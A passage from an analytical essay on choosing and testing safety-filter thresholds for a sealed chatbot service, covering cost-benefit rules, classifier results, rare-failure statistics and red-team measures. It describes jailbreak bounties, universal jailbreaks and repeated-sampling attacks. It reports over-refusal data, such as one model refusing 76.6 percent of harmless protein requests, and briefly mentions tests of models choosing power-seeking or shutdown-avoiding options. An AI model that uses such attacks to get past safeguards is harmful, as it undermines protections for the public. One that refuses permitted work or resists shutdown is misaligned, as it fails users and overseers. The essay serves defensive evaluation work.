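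*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measures this trade-off by varying one filter's threshold. As the threshold rose, the chatbot refused fewer legitimate requests and answered more harmful ones. The filter gave very high scores to nearly all the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, so it let few through at most settings. But the chatbot answered substantially more of the subtler unsafe prompts in another set, XSTest, as the threshold rose. A provider that reported only AdvBench results could make a lax threshold look safe.

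### When blocking is worth its cost

Suppose a conversation has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false refusal. Letting the conversation through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. The provider should block when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + M/F).

This is Learned Hand's comparison applied to one conversation at a time. The usual machine-learning reference for such decisions is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), but the rule applies far more widely. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to offer a donated kidney outside the normal waiting-list order. In its main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of that order counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so a kidney stays in only if the probability that it belongs there is at least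 two-thirds. For a chatbot, missing a harmful conversation is usually far worse than refusing a harmless one. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the provider should block any conversation with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Even if the provider follows this rule perfectly, most of the people it blocks may be innocent.

A classifier's score is usually not the probability in this formula. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that a conversation is harmful, but only if half of all conversations are harmful. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 99 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,000. The conversation is almost certainly harmless, but at the costs above, the rule would still block it if the score were used as the probability.

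The base rate matters as much as the costs. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best classifier depends on a single ratio, the harmful share times the cost of a miss divided by the harmless share times the cost of a false alarm. A provider that underestimates the base rate tenfold therefore makes practically the same error as one that underestimates the cost of a miss tenfold.

### Ten million conversations a day

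Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. At threshold A, its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. At the stricter threshold B, it catches 97 and wrongly blocks 2 percent. The table also includes a better classifier, which catches 95 and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent. In the table, a false refusal is assumed to cost $1. A miss would cost $10,000 if one harmful conversation in 1,000 led to a $10 million injury, and $50,000 if five did.

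| Setting | Harmful conversations stopped | Harmless ones blocked | Daily cost if a miss costs $10,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Threshold A | 90 | 50,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 |
| Threshold B | 97 | 200,000 | $230,000 | $350,000 |
| Better classifier | 95 | 5,000 | $55,000 | $255,000 |

Moving from A to B stops seven more harmful conversations and blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones, or about 21,400 for each extra harmful conversation stopped. B is therefore better than A only if missing one harmful conversation is worse than 21,400 false refusals. B's average is about 2,060 false refusals per harmful conversation stopped, so a provider that quoted the average would understate the false refusals added by moving from A to B about tenfold.

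The better classifier beats A on both counts, so choosing it over A doesn't require weighing annoyed users against injuries. That makes it the reasonable alternative design a court would look for. A provider that kept A would have to defend its choice on other grounds, such as the cost of developing or running the better classifier. At the lower cost of a miss, switching would save $95,000 a day. The better classifier doesn't beat B on both counts, because B stops two more harmful conversations, though it adds about 97,500 false refusals for each one. Anyone considering B should first check how many harmful conversations the better classifier catches at a lower threshold.

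The cost of a false refusal also varies by subject. A refusal is a nuisance to a chemistry student, but it may do real damage to a bereaved person who wanted to talk. If refusing the bereaved person costs $20 instead of $1, moving from A to B makes sense only when a miss costs more than about $430,000. A provider therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

Common shortcuts for choosing a threshold ignore how much harm each kind of error does. One option in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) is to maximise Youden's J, the share of harmful items caught minus the share of harmless items blocked. In the example, J is 0.895 for A, 0.950 for B and 0.9495 for the better classifier, so this method would choose B. It gives one percentage point of the harmful conversations (one a day) the same weight as one percentage point of the harmless ones (100,000 a day). The paper's "pessimistic" threshold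 is the lowest score of any known harmful example. The filter then catches all of those examples, but a single unusual one can lower the threshold for every user, and the next harmful conversation may still score below it.

Many developers use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests filters on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two popular filters, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 scores at around 0.1. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of blocked items that were really harmful. It doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is either, and *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* warns that the threshold with the best F1 may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of false refusals.

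### What developers have achieved

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are a real example of a better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The developers write a "constitution" listing permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content, such as ways to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both, which the developers translate, paraphrase and disguise with known jailbreaks. They use these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier updates its score with every word or part-word and can stop an answer partway through.

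No one found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, but it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74 percent. For a third version, limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set caps on false refusals. One cap allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The third version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent and added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points.

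Human attackers spent the 3,000 hours on a prototype that was too strict to release, but the 0.38 percent comes from the third version, which they never tested in that programme. An assessor should accept a catch rate and a false-refusal rate as a pair only if both come from the same system at the same threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt system with two stages. A probe, a tiny classifier that uses the model's internal calculations, scores every exchange. If the score passes a low threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system blocks it only if the weighted average of the two scores is high enough. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the final refusal rate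 was 0.05 percent.

| System | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious holes found per 1,000 attack queries | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| One classifier that sees prompt and response together | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

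The final system beats the older pair on all three measures, although its attack figure is based on a single vulnerability and the attackers' questions and rewards changed between tests. Most of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent did not come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design with thresholds that refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, it refused 0.073 percent of real traffic. A plaintiff could cite these results as evidence that an accurate weapons filter is feasible and cheap. They are weaker evidence for a suicide filter, because dangerous and harmless conversations about suicide can look much more alike.

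Filters that other companies can download seem to make more false refusals. *Exstill* (2026) compares its makers' own filter with public ones on 72,229 test items in six languages. Three of the public filters flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of harmless content, compared with 9.8 percent for the makers' filter. The makers have an interest in their filter doing well, and benchmarks tend to contain more harmless items that look harmful than ordinary traffic does. But even at a tenth of the 17.8 percent rate, a filter would block about 178,000 harmless conversations a day in the example.

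A low refusal rate across all traffic can also hide a very high one for a small group. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in 47 sets of three. Each set repeated the same task with three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated microbe. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 percent of the harmless requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent. Both refused all of the riskiest requests, so Opus 4.7's extra strictness made no difference there. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0 percent of the harmless requests and 81.7 percent of the riskiest.

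Weidener and colleagues count refusals in the riskiest group as correct, which is debatable because those requests were also framed as legitimate research. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests. The Claude models and Grok refused all of these in every trial, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 trials. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason label, which suggests a fixed filter around the model more than case-by-case judgement. Testing the model alone could miss such a filter, so anyone assessing a service whose conversations no one can read needs results for the complete system.

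### Choosing a threshold without reviewers

A service whose staff can read conversations can use one threshold for flagging a conversation and a much higher one for blocking it. *Humble Machines* (2022) describes a grey band around a threshold where a person can take over the decision. If the better classifier in the example flagged conversations instead of blocking them, reviewers would have about 5,100 to check each day. At three minutes each, that is a day's work for 32 people. The 5,000 innocent users would notice nothing, but a stranger would have looked at their conversations.

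A sealed service has to act at once or not at all, so letting a conversation through carries more risk. If human review would have prevented half the harm from the conversations that the filter let through, the expected cost of a miss is $5,000 for the readable service and $10,000 for the sealed one. With false refusals at $1, the readable service should block at a probability of 1 in 5,000 and the sealed one at 1 in 10,000. Meta's decision to err on the side of refusing in Incognito Chat is consistent with this reasoning, and it means that users get some extra false refusals in exchange for privacy.

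Anthropic's two-stage design could partly make up for the human review that sealing prevents. Neither stage requires a human reader, so a sealed service could run both inside the TEE and give doubtful exchanges a more careful automatic check. This would reduce hasty refusals, but it would not let anyone follow up on a dangerous case or discover that both classifiers share a blind spot.

A harder problem is that a sealed provider can't measure its base rate of harmful conversations. Suppose it wants to block any conversation with at least a 1 in 10,000 probability of being harmful. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the score threshold for the classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples should be about 0.91. If private use makes harmful conversations five times as common, the threshold should be about 0.67. Christakis and Swire note that the provider sets the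 threshold but never sees the resulting refusals, so Meta couldn't learn from the service's ordinary operation which threshold to use.

A sealed provider can partly substitute public conversations for its own traffic when setting thresholds. Anthropic's first three systems in the table all had thresholds based on a 0.1 percent refusal rate on WildChat, and their rates on real traffic were lower, between 0.036 and 0.073 percent. A sealed provider could use the same method and expect roughly the right false-refusal rate. Unlike Anthropic, however, it couldn't check the result on its own traffic, and the match might be worse for a service that people choose for questions they want to hide. False alarms can also exceed the target on new data. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds that gave 5 percent false alarms on training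 images gave about 6 percent on new ones.

### Responses between answering and refusing

A chatbot can also respond in ways that fall between a full answer and a refusal. Suppose that a partial answer, with general information but no working instructions, leaves a tenth of the harm and costs a harmless user 30 cents. With a miss at $10,000 and a full refusal at $1, the expected costs are:

- full answer: 10,000p
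- partial answer: 1,000p + 0.30(1 − p)
- refusal: 1 − p

The full answer has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is below about 1 in 30,000, refusal has the lowest above about 1 in 1,400, and the partial answer has the lowest in between. The partial answer is especially useful in a sealed service because it covers the kind of doubtful cases that a readable service could send to a reviewer.

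OpenAI trains its models to respond this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited "safe completion", and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, the reward for each response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. Detailed bomb instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

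Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. However, an automated grader found that the safe-completion model failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity. In a separate test on biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent for the older, refusal-trained o3. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5 being more capable. The main tests used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts. The provider of a sealed service can't read its users' conversations, so it would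 have to get prompts from somewhere else.

Users also mind partial answers less than flat refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 responses to requests with an assigned innocent or malicious motive. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with refusals, and the motive made almost no difference. This supports penalizing partial answers less than refusals, but the participants were playing a role and had nothing at stake. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and did not state that anything was left out. Someone with a real medical question could think such an answer was complete. A sealed chatbot should therefore say when it is withholding information, especially since no one will review the exchange.

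Partial answers are also harder to measure. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they analysed often hedged but still helped with the riskiest requests. A simple count of refusals would record these answers as compliance, so graders have to judge how much dangerous detail each one contains. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that avoids some of this difficulty. It leaves the boundary for refusals where it is and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

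The other graded responses also work inside a TEE, and each suits different harms.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General information without instructions | Some missing detail | An expert attacker may need only a hint |
| Crisis resources alongside the answer | A moment's annoyance | Does little about a threat to someone else |
| Slower replies after repeated suspicious requests | Waiting | The attacker can start a new session |
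| Ending the chat | Losing the whole conversation | May leave a suicidal user with no one to talk to |

The threshold for showing crisis resources can be very low because showing them unnecessarily does little harm. If a helpline number would prevent a tenth of a harm valued at $10,000, and the burden on an uninterested user is valued at two cents, the chatbot should offer the number whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 50,000. Ending the chat needs much stronger evidence. Several suspicious requests in a row can provide it, but they are not independent evidence, since a novelist may ask six dark questions for the same innocent reason.

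### What a developer should disclose

An outsider can check a developer's choice of threshold only with the figures behind it. The developer of a sealed service should disclose:

- for each kind of harm, the curve of misses against false refusals for the complete system;
- the threshold it chose, and how many extra false refusals it accepted to stop one more harmful conversation;
- the base rate it assumed, and its reasons;
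- the source of the test data, who labelled it, and how obvious the harmful examples are;
- both error rates for each language and age group;
- what the chatbot does at each threshold, including partial answers;
- the other classifiers and thresholds it considered, and why it rejected them.

The whole curve matters because two classifiers' curves can cross, with one better at low rates of false refusal and the other at high rates. Drummond and Holte's *Cost Curves* (2006) repeats an older warning that a score averaged over every possible weighting of the two kinds of error is worthless if the real weighting is known to lie on one side of the crossing. Developers can still provide a curve for a filter that only answers "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) constructs one from the probability that the model gives to each answer.

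A filter's results in English can be misleading about its performance in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to stop the filter from treating non-Latin script as suspicious in itself, and reports misses and false refusals separately across 17 languages. Both rates are needed because a filter that never blocks anything has no false refusals. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026) highlights low false-refusal rates only for filters that catch at least half of the harmful prompts.

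Even two averages per language may be too coarse. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses in ten languages. A language's average failure rate predicted individual failures with a score of only 0.531, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The failure rate for each prompt in each language scored 0.896. A developer should therefore divide results by type of request as well as by language.

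The cause of a failure determines whether a new threshold will fix it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a method that pushes a model towards refusing when a classifier labels the prompt harmful. Most of the remaining failures in Google's Gemma were classification errors, which a better threshold would largely correct. When Alibaba's Qwen failed, the classifier had usually been right but the model had answered anyway, so adjusting the threshold would have helped little.

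Age groups need separate figures because the harm from errors differs. If a missed harmful request does twice as much harm when the user is 14, the provider should block at about half the probability of harm it uses for adults. The tests should include conversations written the way teenagers write. They should also cover children using the adult setting, since some users of a sealed service will lie when asked to confirm their age.

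Publishing all of this, particularly the test prompts, could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for that reason. But the error rates reveal little about how to beat a filter, and the developer can give the prompts and exact settings to an auditor in confidence. Weidener and colleagues similarly withheld the text of their 15 plainly harmful requests but published a digital fingerprint of each, so anyone who later obtains the text through approved channels can confirm it is the version used in the study.

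## What pre-release testing can show about rare failures

Developers usually measure error rates on a few hundred or a few thousand test conversations, but the failures that cause deaths may be much rarer than one in a few thousand. If a chatbot encourages suicide once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 has a 95 percent chance of finding no such case, and the developer can truthfully report no failures. Staff who can read a service's conversations may discover these failures after release, but the provider of a sealed service has to work out beforehand how many could still occur when testing found none.

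### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation has the same small probability *p* of going badly, and a developer runs *n* independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

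Under the rule of three, n tests without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, crediting the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3 percent. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, at least 95 in 100 such test programmes would turn up a failure.

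The table applies the rule to a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day.

| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To show that a service will average less than one failure over some period, a developer needs to run about three times as many tests as the service will have conversations in that period, and see no failures. To show that this chatbot will average less than one failure a year, its developer would need 11 billion tests.

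Narrower claims are easier to support. To claim that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations with suicidal adults goes badly, a provider needs 3,000 simulated conversations without a failure. To claim that at most 1 in 200 medical answers contains a dangerous error, it needs only 600 answers without one. But a good model can fail such a test by chance. A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the claimed limit would pass all 3,000 suicide simulations only 74 percent of the time. The provider would do better to run 10,000 simulations and allow up to four failures. That supports the same claim with the same confidence, and a model with a fifth of the claimed failure rate would pass about 95 percent of the time.

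The rule also assumes independent tests and a perfect grader. If a developer makes 10,000 tests by rewording 100 prompts, and the model treats every version of a prompt alike, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests. The limit is then 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. An automatic grader that overlooks half of all bad answers doubles the limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly changed reliability estimates. The tests must also resemble real conversations, which is hard to confirm when no one can read those conversations.

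### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Safety engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

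Fixing bugs as testers find them does not solve the problem, because each successive bug tends to be rarer and so takes longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs whose bugs testers had removed one at a time. Even in the most favourable case, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 45,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. Chatbot developers can also speed up testing, by running thousands of identical copies at once. Three million test conversations are less than a third of a day's traffic in the example, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was for aircraft. Realistic conversations and reliable grading are harder to get, and Butler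 and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the cars would need only a few million miles to show that their injury rate was no higher. Similarly, testing can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical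 answers, but it may not be practical for measuring the chatbot's rarest and worst failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether other evidence, such as the developer's record, could show what testing cannot. If all *n* of the developer's earlier products met a target, and the assessor started with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give only 90 percent, and the formula applies only if the next product resembles the others.

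A second layer of protection can also make failures rarer, but usually by less than multiplying the two layers' failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately built systems tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and a classifier misses 1 in 1,000. If the two failed independently, the combined rate would be one in a million. But if the classifier misses a tenth of the requests that get past the model, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Only tests of the two layers together can reveal the combined rate.

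British nuclear regulators' guidelines, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. The designers had to get any further safety from separate mechanisms.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian calculation starts with a *prior*, the assessor's belief about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with each result. This seems fairer for a developer with a strong design.

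Littlewood and Strigini found that an assessor with almost no prior belief about a system can conclude, after a period without failures, only that it has an even chance of another period as long. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 10 million conversations without one would be about one in a thousand. They also asked how confident an assessor would have to be beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In their example, the assessor had to start with a 46 percent belief that it would, so the test raised that belief by only four percentage points.

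Assessors also have no neutral way to express ignorance. The uniform prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Both are standard priors meant to carry no opinion, but after 10,000 clean tests, the uniform prior leads to an expected 1,000 failures a day in the example and the Jeffreys prior to 500. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and advises assessors to be "candid" instead of conservative, building a full prior from everything they know.

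Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, are wary of requiring a complete prior, as that advice does. Few assessors can justify one, and the parts they fill in for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Their method needs only a belief that the assessor can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the engineers have met a strict goal, and assumes the worst about everything else.

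Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal, ε, and let *p* be the limit the provider wants to claim. In the worst case, the remaining belief, 1 − θ, sits just above *p*. Each clean test makes the good case a little more likely, and after *n* of them the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n). A confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the provider needs enough tests to satisfy

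[θ/(1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n) = 19.

For the self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who was only 10 percent confident would need 476 million. The next table uses the same method for a chatbot, with a goal of one failure in 100 million conversations and a claim of less than one in a million.

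| Confidence before testing that the chatbot meets the goal | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | None |

The last row is correct because someone who starts out 95 percent sure needs no tests to reach 95 percent confidence. A court or regulator that receives a Bayesian estimate should therefore first ask where the prior came from. For a car, prior confidence can come from a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A chatbot's backup is usually another neural network, so it is hard to see what would justify 90 percent prior confidence.

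Updating a system also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a failure. Zhao and colleagues' method requires about 19 million more if the assessor has a 1 percent doubt that the new version is at least as safe, and about 170 million more if the doubt is 20 percent. A provider that replaces its chatbot's model every few months should expect to repeat much of its testing each time.

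### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only whether a model passes or fails a test discards information, because some passes are much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures that have not yet happened. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the thousandth try. The researchers call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They estimate this probability for every test query, rank the queries by it, and study how it rises towards the top of the ranking.

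Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and storms, to estimate how the highest probability climbs as the number of queries grows. They convert each query's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p). In theory, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

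Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have one of at least one in 10,000. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts −log p by a third. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold step cuts the remaining value by a third.

| Riskiest query among | Elicitation probability | Source |
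|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | Forecast |

The developer would probably have seen no failures in its 1,000 tests, but the forecast is that the riskiest of a day's 10 million queries has about a one-in-six chance of getting a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers used small samples to forecast the riskiest query in much larger ones. When they forecast 90,000 queries from 900, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, the figure was 72 percent. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence in a model's safety.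 The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests used a stand-in for real harm, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because such stand-ins take little computation. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for behaviour no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When none of the test instructions had made it prefer the bad option, the forecast of its highest probability of choosing that option was off by an average of 14 percentage points.

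The method is attractive for a sealed service because it needs no user conversations beyond a representative test set. But Jones and colleagues forecast to at most a thousand times the scale of their tests. Forecasting a single day of 10 million conversations from 1,000 tests would require a ten-thousandfold extension. They also assumed that users would keep asking the same kinds of question and that attackers would not adapt.

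### What later work found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) make the most direct criticism in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecast to real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

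Part of the explanation is that the line may bend. More troubling, real use may include a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. The ten highest test scores would then describe the wrong population, and no change to the line would help. By the rule of three, a kind of conversation that never appears among 10,000 representative tests may still account for 3,000 of the 10 million conversations each day.

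Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only changes that lower a risk score, so the model can't become predictable by becoming worse. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game about keeping a password secret and about 14 in a grid with traps. On the toxic prompts, where they changed a small model as little as possible, the typical improvement was about threefold. The idea is promising, but the developer still seems to need a training set that contains the rare kinds of input.

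In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticise the stand-ins used by Jones and colleagues for being hand-crafted, and present a more efficient way to estimate the probabilities themselves. They adjust the model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce equally good estimates. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a single wording is a poor guide to real use.

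A developer can do all this before release, whether or not it seals the service. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to measure single rare events precisely, and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives assessors a way to estimate rare failures without access to the model's internals. It also notes that a search for the worst prompts can find failures without showing how probable they are. Neither kind of estimate applies when someone is deliberately looking for the failure.

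### Why attacks need a different measure

Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Ordinary users will type it by accident about once in ten days. An attacker who discovers it will use it every time, so the failure rate for that person is 100 percent. The difficulty of finding the prompt protects the public, so the useful measure is the skill, time and money that a successful attack takes. The weapons example earlier in the safety argument used one such measure, the number of days that filters add to an attacker's work.

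The simplest attack is to repeat a request until the model happens to fail. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful questions to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each question once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. A request that succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in that many tries. A sealed service that keeps no record of past sessions can't detect someone who keeps starting again, so it needs a strict cap on requests, and testers should work under the same cap.

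Two red-team tests of Anthropic's early weapons filters took a similar number of hours but had different results. In a bounty programme for the first prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 people spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later system, covering chemical weapons, to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

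The two results are less contradictory than they look, even if we ignore the differences between the systems. Applied loosely to hours, the rule of three means that 3,000 hours without a break are compatible with a rate of one break per 1,000 hours. But hours are not interchangeable the way test conversations are, because one skilled attacker may find in an afternoon a break that a hundred others never find. A large public can also exceed the bounty programme's total hours in one evening, if 10,000 people each spend an hour attacking a new chatbot.

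The time testers of known skill take to find the first break is more informative than the total. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The safeguards had improved greatly but still failed, and the institute found such jailbreaks in every system it tested. A provider that reports only "no universal jailbreak found" may have used weaker testers or stopped too soon. An assessor should ask who the testers were, what they were paid, what access they had and how long the fastest of them took.

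Hours of testing are harder to interpret when the attackers are automated, because a developer can buy more attempts by spending more on computing. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, with the aim of finding the worse failure. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference. A budget in dollars may be easier to compare between providers than hours, if they also report which attacking model they used.

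### When one break spreads

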